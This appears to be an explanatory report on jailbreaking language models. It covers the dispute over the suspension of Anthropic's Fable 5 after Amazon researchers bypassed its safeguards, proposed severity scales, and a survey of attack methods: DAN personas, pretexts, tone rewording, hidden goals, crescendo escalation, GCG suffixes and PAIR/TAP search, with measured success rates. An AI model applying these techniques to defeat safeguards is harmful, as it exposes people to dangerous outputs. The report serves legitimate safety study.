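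The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it would comply.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so we can infer little from it about how Fable 5 would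 respond to a different one.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the report. So the change mainly stops people from using the technique to get more advanced help from Fable 5, and does much less to prevent them from getting the help that Amazon's researchers got.

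### Had the safeguards failed?

Most of the information here about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which says the letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and said they had given it only verbal evidence. The case for the government's action must therefore rest largely on the known facts, but it is stronger than Anthropic's first statement suggests.

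Fable 5 is safe to release only if its safeguards work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users, but outside researchers got around part of the safeguards within three days. A government that sees one successful bypass can't rule out a worse one.

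The exploit code is also hard to dismiss as harmless, because Anthropic's draft framework lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 should block. Yet the company describes the behaviour in Amazon's report as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Its June 12 statement mentioned a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which it first mentioned in its June 30 account.

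Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its researchers gave the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model they tried, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company also said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

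Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak set an impossible standard. It suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. A comparison with GPT-5.5 supports this argument. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The model was still publicly available in June, though OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then.

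A possible reply is that the government could apply the standard only to models whose abilities, without safeguards, go well beyond what is already available. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to rest on technical facts and a transparent process set out in law. It said the June 12 order met neither condition.

The two sides' positions depend partly on whether severity means what a jailbreak has produced or what it could produce. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about what this one has produced. If Anthropic's tests are sound, the vulnerabilities and exploit code in Amazon's report gave attackers no new capability, and a jailbreak limited to those results would be CJS-0. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the jailbreak could produce, because a technique that finds easy flaws in one program might find difficult ones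 in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but its published account does not describe a systematic attempt to find the technique's limits.

Anthropic wrote the scale, but it is also a party to the dispute and has the most to gain from a low rating. It first outlined the four axes in the same post that announced the end of the controls. The rule that scoring ends if the capability gain is zero closely follows the argument Anthropic had made on June 12. Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, and Amazon is also helping to draft the framework. The rule may still be right despite these overlapping roles, and there are good reasons to treat a jailbreak that reveals only public knowledge as minor.

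The strongest outside support Anthropic cites comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This does not settle how serious the hole was, because a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a hole.

### When a bypass counts as a jailbreak

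A separate argument over Fable 5 began days after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker who specialises in AI claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The company's reason, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, was that the technique did not bypass the safety classifiers.

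The reply uses "jailbreak" more narrowly than Anthropic's other publications do. Anthropic's draft framework describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and counts the model's training to refuse as one of them. A prompt that overcomes a trained refusal is therefore a jailbreak under the framework, even if there is nothing for the classifiers to block, but it is a jailbreak in the reply's sense only if it also gets past the classifiers.

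Both meanings are useful, but for different purposes. Someone studying how a model decides to refuse wants to know about every failure of that decision, while someone judging the danger of a hosted service cares more about what reaches the user. Disputes arise when one party announces a jailbreak in the first sense and the other denies it in the second, and both can be right.

The framework does not cover some bypasses. For example, Anthropic does not try to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts.

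### Later ratings and criticism

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still called the CJS scale an early draft. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had also proposed a rating system. It was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way of rating software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, but it is unclear whether the Forum developed its proposal from Anthropic's draft.

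Some security specialists support a common scale. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that when a type of security problem will never go away completely, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to fix first. It says the cybersecurity industry took two decades to learn this from software vulnerabilities.

FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation, tests models for many developers before release. Its head, Adam Gleave, writing with co-authors in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, says that when FAR.AI reports a problem, developers listen but dispute its severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. A published scale would give developers and outside researchers the same criteria for judging severity, but developers would still control the grading unless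 governments or independent testers also applied the scale.

Other measures of severity give different answers because they compare different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 that 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses in AI models, uses to rank jailbreaks:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the outputs)

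A jailbreak that gets full marks for flexibility and danger but works on only one of ten models, from one of five developers, scores 6.65. If it worked on all ten, it would score 10. The formula has no separate term for what existing tools can do, so it favours techniques that work on every model. The CJS scale, by contrast, can give its highest ratings to a jailbreak that works on a single model, if that model can do things that no other can.

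FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests four models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each one to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI published the results four weeks after Fable 5's return, so they probably reflect the strengthened safeguards rather than the ones Amazon's researchers got around.

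Some models are easy to jailbreak, which creates a problem for any scale based on capability gain. If an attacker can easily get dangerous help from one company's model, getting the same help from another company's model adds little, so the second jailbreak looks minor. Each company could then point to the others' weaknesses to explain why its own did not matter. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in its comparison after the Amazon report by saying that the other models had found the vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. A shared standard would need to state whether the tools that attackers "already have" include jailbroken models from other companies, or only models working as intended.

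## Linguistic attacks: role-play, framing and persuasion

Linguistic attacks need no special software or access to the model's parameters, so they are often easy to find and use. They work because a model learns to refuse from examples, and most harmful requests in those examples state their aim openly, in neutral language and in one message. The model can come to rely on these features as cues for refusal. An attacker can then remove a cue, or add something that outweighs it, without changing the goal. Some attacks give the model a character to play, while others give a reason for the request, change its tone, or spread it over several messages. Many real prompts combine these methods.

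### Personas

The best-known persona attack is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of prompts that ChatGPT users began sharing in late 2022. Users told the model to play an AI without rules, and kept rewriting the prompts as OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse earlier versions. Galisai and colleagues cite DAN as an example of a prompt that combines several techniques. Developers also began to train models against role-play attacks, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3.

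A persona can work even when the prompt states the harmful request openly. Developers train a model to refuse as one character, an assistant that follows the company's rules. If the prompt assigns another character, the model can't both stay in role and refuse, which is a case of competing objectives.

Reasoning could help against role-play attacks, because the model can note in its trace that the character is invented but the instructions would be real. It could also make these attacks more effective. If the model uses its trace to work out how the character would behave, it produces more text in the character's voice, and its answer then depends on that text.

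Role-play still works on many recent models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models for the network equipment company Cisco and compared five strategies for attacks over several messages. Role-play had the highest average success rate, 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, 20.0%. Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. For each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

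### Fiction, research and authority

Other attacks change the stated reason for the request rather than the model's role. A fictional frame removes signs of real intent by making a character the one who wants the information, but working instructions are just as useful to a reader inside a story. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian article based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, mentions a user who presented a request for a weapon recipe as a family bedtime story.

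Users who claim to be doing research or to have authority leave the request openly dangerous but offer a respectable purpose that may outweigh the danger. Persuasion attacks, as Galisai and colleagues describe them, appeal to the model's empathy or describe a severe situation that seems to justify an exception. Criminals use such pretexts too. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, based on attackers' prompt logs, that safeguards failed against claims of ownership and divided tasks.

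A model can't simply ignore what users say about their purpose, because many of them are telling the truth. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt tests chatbots, often by playing a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. His description of himself is accurate, but a malicious user could type the same words. Esvelt wants companies to withhold more biological information and share it only with approved users. Companies could then check who a user is instead of relying on what the user claims.

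Refusing prompts because they contain alarming words can also block legitimate questions. According to Digi.no, Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship.

A reasoning model can compare a user's stated purpose with the help they request. A novelist needs a scene to be convincing but doesn't need the chemistry to work, so a request for exact quantities is suspicious. However, thinking longer can't reveal whether a user who claims to be a virologist is telling the truth. If the model accepts the claim at the start of its trace, further reasoning may only give it more reasons to help.

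### Tone, tense and verse

An attacker can also reword a harmful request as a question about how people did something in the past, so that it reads like history, or as a poem, so that it looks like a literary exercise. These changes remove wording that a model may have learned to associate with refusal, so they fit mismatched generalisation. An emotional tone can create a conflict between goals if the model has learned to respond to distress or curiosity with help.

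Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, measured the effect of tone. They took 512 harmful requests from three existing collections and put each into 11 styles, including fearful, curious, polite, flattering and threatening, first with a fixed template and then by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite it naturally. They sent the resulting prompts to 16 models, most of them open-weight, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. In a further test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the styled prompts in a neutral tone before the models saw them.

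The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across the 16 models, calculated from Panda and Rai's figures.

| Collection | Original wording | Styled with templates | Styled by GPT-4.1 | Rewritten neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 19.8% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 45.4% | 48.7% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 19.8% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

The largest increase was for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model, whose ASR on the HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. Larger models were not always safer. With GPT-4.1's styled versions, ASR fell from 74.0% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 7.0% for the largest, but it was 63.0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and only 19.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. xAI's Grok 4 was the only reasoning model in the group. Its ASR rose from 14.0% to 28.5% on HarmBench and quadrupled on MultiJail, but hardly changed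 on JailbreakHub.

These figures probably overstate the effect of tone, because a request appears to count as broken if any of its 11 styled versions worked, while the original wording got only one try. Panda and Rai also report a rate for each style. On HarmBench, the most effective styles were curious (13.8%), fearful (13.2%) and compassionate (12.2%). The other eight all did worse than the original wording, which averaged 10.4%, and passive-aggressive requests succeeded only 2.3% of the time. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the best single tone added about three percentage points, and much of the reported increase came from having 11 versions to try.

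Varying the tone still mattered, though. On HarmBench, about three-quarters of the requests that succeeded in their fearful versions had failed in their original wording. An attacker who can try several tones may therefore succeed on many more requests than one who uses only the best tone, even though no single tone is very effective.

Neutral rewriting reversed almost all of the increase on HarmBench, lowering the average from 36.1% to 11.0%. Panda and Rai take this as causal evidence that style drives many of the jailbreaks. The JailbreakHub result complicates that conclusion, because neutral rewriting reduced the rate to 5.7%, far below the 32.1% for the original requests. In that test, GPT-4.1 must have changed more than the tone the researchers had added. It may have softened the requests or removed tricks already in them.

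In this experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the styled prompts, neutralised them and graded the replies. Two people checked its grading on 400 replies. It matched their labels in 92.5% of cases, missed a harmful reply in 6.0% and flagged a harmless one as harmful in 1.5%. But those were replies to the original requests, so the check did not measure how well GPT-4.1 graded replies to emotional ones.

The rewriting test suggests how reasoning might help. A reasoning model could restate an emotional request in plain words itself, as GPT-4.1 did for the other models. But outside rewriting reduced Grok 4's rate on HarmBench from 28.5% to 5.5%, which suggests that Grok 4 doesn't reliably restate requests this way, or doesn't always act on what it has restated.

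### Hidden goals

A user who phrases a request fearfully or politely still states the goal. In an April 2026 study, Galisai and colleagues tested rewrites that conceal the goal as well as change the style, extending their earlier work on harmful requests written as poems and tales. Each prompt hid a harmful aim in an unusual text and gave the model a scholarly task to perform on it, so that doing the task well would also produce the harmful answer. The five kinds of task involved narrative analysis, bureaucratic language, textual interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir.

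These prompts remove the familiar wording and give the model a task that looks legitimate and competes with refusal. The theological debates had the highest ASR (64.7%) and the memoirs the lowest (36.8%), compared with 3.84% for the original requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the new versions without adapting them to any particular model, and the attacker could send only one message. The ASR was the share of replies that the graders marked unsafe, so extra tries can't explain the increase, though they may in Panda and Rai's study.

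The results varied greatly between the 31 models. The table covers 12 of these models, with separate figures for requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each weapons figure is based on only about 45 prompts.

| Model | All rewritten requests | Weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% | 33.3% |
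| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41.1% | 26.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 61.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 88.9% |

Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that the developer's safety training matters more than size or general ability. All the Claude models scored 25.5% or below, and all the Gemini models scored above 70%. Reasoning skill does not explain this order, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is a strong reasoning model but gave unsafe replies more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

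The grading probably makes the rates somewhat too high. Three open-weight models, which were also among the 31 tested, judged each reply by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases they could not settle. The judges had to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain, and were given the reply but not the request. This affects a rambling literary analysis more than a plain refusal, so the bias could widen the gap between the rewritten and original requests, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

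Reasoning could help a model notice that the scholarly task has a dangerous answer. But the model also has to reason to work out what the text means before it can reply. Galisai and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that structured, multi-step analysis can shift a model from refusing the task to completing it. A strong model might find a hidden request that a weak one might miss, and treat it as the solution to a puzzle.

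### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also split a request across a conversation, starting with something harmless and asking for a little more each time. This is called gradual escalation, or sometimes a crescendo attack. A user of the newspaper's crossword chatbot might ask how a type of clue works, then how today's clue fits the pattern, and then what each part of it stands for. Each question sounds like part of a lesson, but the replies together reveal the answer.

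A check of only the latest message will miss this gradual escalation, because the message may contain nothing forbidden when its meaning depends on earlier ones. Each message is also only slightly more specific than the last, so none clearly marks the point where the conversation became harmful. The Network World article reposted by longform.social explains that intent builds across exchanges while each prompt seems benign in isolation.

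The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it is continuing. After explaining one step, it may treat the next as a natural continuation, and refusing would seem inconsistent. The complete harmful request no longer appears in one place, and the model's tendency to stay consistent outweighs any remaining cues to refuse.

Checking the whole conversation helps, but students also move from general questions to specific ones, so a model that treats every such conversation as an attack will refuse many honest users.

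Reasoning gives a model a chance to review the conversation and check what its answers amount to together. But reasoning could also help the attacker, because in some attacks the user splits a harmful request into pieces that the model has to put back together. Mia and colleagues classify these as attacks on planning and reasoning because they exploit the way a model works through a problem.

A longer conversation also gives the attacker more tries, which can raise the success rate without any gradual build-up. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see the defender's previous replies and change its approach, but the defender treated every message as a new conversation. The ASR was 0–1% on the first message and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds. Repeated tries may explain much of this increase, since an independent 1% chance of success in each round would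 produce a rate of 14% after 15 rounds.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco has published some of the largest tests of attacks that span several messages. Its earlier study of eight open-weight models found success rates from about 26% to about 93%, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, one of the smallest models in the study, had the lowest rate.

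Conley and Chang published the test of 15 closed models in May 2026. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and, separately, about 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The strategies included role-play, gradual escalation, splitting up a task and reframing a request after a refusal.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
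| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Single-message results poorly predicted how models handled a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe against single messages, but multi-message attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude. Amazon's models did better against several messages than against one. Extra turns should not make an attacker less effective, so this suggests that the two sets of attacks also differed in difficulty. The gap between the two columns therefore does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

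The two Grok settings can be compared more fairly because both faced the same tests. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of attacks spread over several messages, which supports the idea that reasoning can help a model recognize them. Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest rate of the 15. This is only one pair of settings from one company, and a later section compares more reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models.

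Cisco chose its prompts partly because they had worked well before, so the success rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The rates are percentages of individual attacks. A conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. Conley and Chang used success labels from Cisco's evaluation process without rechecking them, and they do not report how much of the labelling people did or how often graders agreed. They also tested the models directly, without the extra filters that a finished product might have.

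Press coverage that summer linked these rates to biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. It also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. That range matches the one in the May study, which covered many kinds of harmful request. The 88% was for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. It is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons, and Grok is not one of the three models the article names in connection with them.

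The biological test, as The Next Web describes it, shows that such attacks can succeed, but not how often. The article gives neither the number of attempts nor the grading method, and it does not compare the answers with what the researchers could have found elsewhere. Experts called some of ChatGPT's answers about poisons and biological weapons "dangerously accurate", but those answers came from ordinary users' conversations, not Cisco's test.

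Galisai and colleagues' figures for weapons requests are more informative, although they cover single messages and include chemical and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe replies to 61.4% of these requests, GPT-5.4 to 24.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 to none. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Even if she is right, some models require more persistence than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, for less than an estimated $14,000.

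## Adversarial suffixes and automated search for prompts

A person has to invent a role-play or an excuse, and a developer who sees it can train the model to recognise it. Automated search removes most of the work of inventing attacks. A program tries many changes to a prompt, measures which ones bring the model closer to complying, and keeps those. The best-known early version produced gibberish, but many newer ones produce ordinary sentences.

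### Making the model agree

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and searched for a suffix to put after it. They did not search for a suffix that would produce one particular harmful answer, because most requests have many possible answers. They aimed for a reply that begins by agreeing, the same weakness that Wei and colleagues had used by asking for an enthusiastic opening. The search makes such an opening likely without asking for it, by minimising this quantity:

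loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

P is the probability that the model will write the whole opening. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given all the text before it. A lower loss means the opening is more likely. The opening also has to restate the request. Otherwise the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would agree to do something harmless.

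Searching through text is difficult because a program can't change a token slightly, as it could change the brightness of a pixel. It has to swap one token for another, and there are too many possible swaps to try them all. Zou and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate how each swap would affect the loss, then tested the promising ones. This method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), requires white-box access.

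Running the search on 25 requests together produced a single suffix that also worked on 98 of 100 new requests with Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model, and on 84 with Meta's Llama 2 7B.

Adversarial suffixes seem to do more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed over 1,000 suffixes made for Google's Gemma 2. Many of them raised the success rate even when the researchers had already written an agreeing opening into the model's reply. Competing objectives can explain why an agreeing opening matters, but not this additional effect.

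### Why a string can work on another model

An attacker can't calculate the gradients of a hosted model, but can run the search on an open model and try the resulting suffix on the hosted one. Zou and colleagues did this with suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Hosted model | Plain request | At least one of four suffixes |
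|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The results in the right-hand column come from more tries than those in the left, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect. The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests with GPT-4, which is still about four times the rate for plain requests.

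Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because training Vicuna on ChatGPT's outputs had given the two models similar weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found evidence for this kind of explanation. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 20 open models and measured how much each pair of models overlapped in which harmless prompts they represented as similar. In pairs with high overlap, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted well whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so similarity is not the only cause.

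The researchers then trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This made the models more alike, and jailbreaks developed for the imitator worked better on the model it imitated. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in their safety training. If so, keeping refusal training secret isn't enough to protect a model from transferred attacks.

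Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found transfer between models much less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they tested 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Models trained on human preferences between answers were extremely hard to break, even with suffixes made specifically for them.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much suffixes vary in effectiveness. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) made one suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on the requests they were made for only 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. The 88% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best suffix using the same 50 requests. Still, a study of a few suffixes can miss the dangerous ones, and an attacker who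 makes dozens needs only one that works.

### Filters and newer models

A filter can detect gibberish without understanding the request by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between at each step. An ordinary sentence might have a perplexity of 20 and a random-looking string one of several thousand, so the filter can block anything above a threshold. Xu and colleagues list this as a defence that needs only one check per prompt and no access to the model's internals, but they did not test it. Error logs, chess notation and text in rare languages can also have high perplexity, so a strict threshold would increase over-refusal.

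Developers can also defend against individual suffixes once they know them. *AmpleGCG* (2024) points out that GCG keeps only one suffix from each search, which leaves developers few to defend against. The paper instead trains a model to generate large numbers of suffixes.

Newer models resist fresh GCG suffixes too. Huang and colleagues ran the original search on Meta's Llama 3 and tried the best suffix on OpenAI's models. It worked on 20% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2% with GPT-4o and none with GPT-4. Even on Llama 3, suffixes made for a particular request worked only 2% of the time.

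GCG's weak point was its objective rather than its use of gibberish. Huang and colleagues changed the search so that it also reduced the activity inside the model that accompanies refusals. This raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 58%, and the best gibberish suffix worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4o. With a search method that produces readable text, the same objective reached 76% on GPT-4o. A low success rate for GCG therefore shows that a model resists a method from 2023, but it is weak evidence that the model resists automated search in general.

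### When the model thinks first

The 2023 objective targets the first words the model writes, which in a reasoning model belong to the thinking trace. Finding a suffix that controls the start of the trace is easier than finding one that controls the start of the answer, but the model can still switch to refusing later in the trace. If the attacker targets the answer instead, the suffix has to work whatever the model writes in the trace, which may run to thousands of tokens and differ each time.

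In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used GCG to attack a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety. They targeted the start of the reasoning trace because they judged that targeting the answer would take too much computing power. About 90% of the attacks failed, based on a calculation from their figures.

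The attack often disrupted the model's reasoning without producing a harmful final answer. In 31% of replies, the model never closed its trace. Sometimes it began to agree and then refused in the same sentence. In other cases, it wrote a harmful answer where the trace should have been, closed the trace, and then gave a safe answer. Kim and colleagues graded only the text after the trace in these cases, so they counted the replies as successful defences. That is reasonable for a service that hides the trace, but anyone running an open-weight model could read the harmful answer.

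They also compared two other versions of the model. One had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning but did not reason. The first was safer against GCG, and the second was safer against readable prompts written by another model. This suggests that a trace gives some protection against suffixes just by coming before the answer. A readable prompt doesn't disrupt the trace, so the outcome depends more on how well the model reasons about the request. The model that combined reasoning with reinforcement learning did best against both attacks.

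Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, used GCG to attack a larger reasoning model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of requests, compared with 62.6% and 39.9% for two much smaller models that do not reason. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the models also differ in safety training and in whether they reason, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The search was also fairly short, and a longer one might have succeeded more often.

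Reasoning gave much less protection against Huang and colleagues' attack. One suffix made on Llama 3 worked on 48% of requests with o1-preview, 54% with o1-mini, 66% with o3-mini and 90% with DeepSeek's hosted reasoning model. Llama 3 doesn't write a thinking trace, so the search for the suffix didn't have to account for one. For GPT-4o, the readable version of the attack got the best result. If the same is true of the reasoning models, these figures are weak evidence of whether gibberish suffixes work on models that think before answering.

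Attackers have also begun to search for text that steers the reasoning itself, as in *BrainwashedLLM* (2026). *BrainwashedLLM* tested only models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

### Models that write the attacks

Even in 2023, suffixes worked better with some human help. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded. A language model can also do this rewording. In a method called PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a grader's score, and writes an improved version.

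Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several approaches at once. The attacker model writes variations on a prompt, the program discards the weak ones, and the attacker model writes new variations on the rest. Against the newspaper's crossword chatbot, one branch might use a story about a puzzle-setter while another uses a lesson on solving clues. If the chatbot refuses the story but answers part of the lesson, the search continues with the lesson.

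Tree-of-attacks has features of both adversarial and linguistic attacks. It is an automated search, like GCG, but its prompts consist of role-play, pretexts and framing that a person could have written. A prompt can be both linguistic and automated because the first term describes its content and the second describes how it was found. Xu and colleagues avoid this overlap by putting attacks written by language models in a separate category.

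A perplexity filter does little against fluent prompts, so defenders need a stronger defence. Mia and colleagues tested one that paraphrases every prompt before it reaches the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of tree-of-attacks from 40% to 2%, but raised the over-refusal rate on a separate set of harmless requests from 8.0% to 33.2%. Defending against prompts one at a time also does little. Xu and colleagues estimate that an attacker model can produce over 100 varied prompts for one goal, compared with fewer than 10 for GCG.

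### What the 2026 reviews measured

Two reviews published in 2026 compared the two families of attack. Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Adaptive, a close relative of GCG, and PAIR, a close relative of tree-of-attacks, but not GCG or tree-of-attacks themselves. LLM-Adaptive uses token probabilities to search for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. The table gives success rates on requests from HarmBench.

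| Model | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 16.5% |

LLM-Adaptive worked almost every time on some models and hardly ever on others, while PAIR had some success with every model. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to better safety training, including o1-mini's training to reason about safety rules. Access may also have played a part, since a search guided by token probabilities is harder to run on a closed model. The top three models in the table have open weights, and the other four are closed.

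Mia and colleagues tested automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 requests. GCG never succeeded, PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests, and tree-of-attacks on 40%. AutoDAN, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve handwritten jailbreaks, had the highest success rate, at 76%.

GCG scored 0% and LLM-Adaptive 97% on very similar Llama models, even though both attacks try to make the model start its reply by agreeing to the request. Xu and colleagues class GCG as working only on single tokens, and LLM-Adaptive as working on whole prompts as well. Together with AutoDAN's result, this suggests that automated search is now most effective when it builds on readable text. The comparison is rough because the reviews used different requests and graders.

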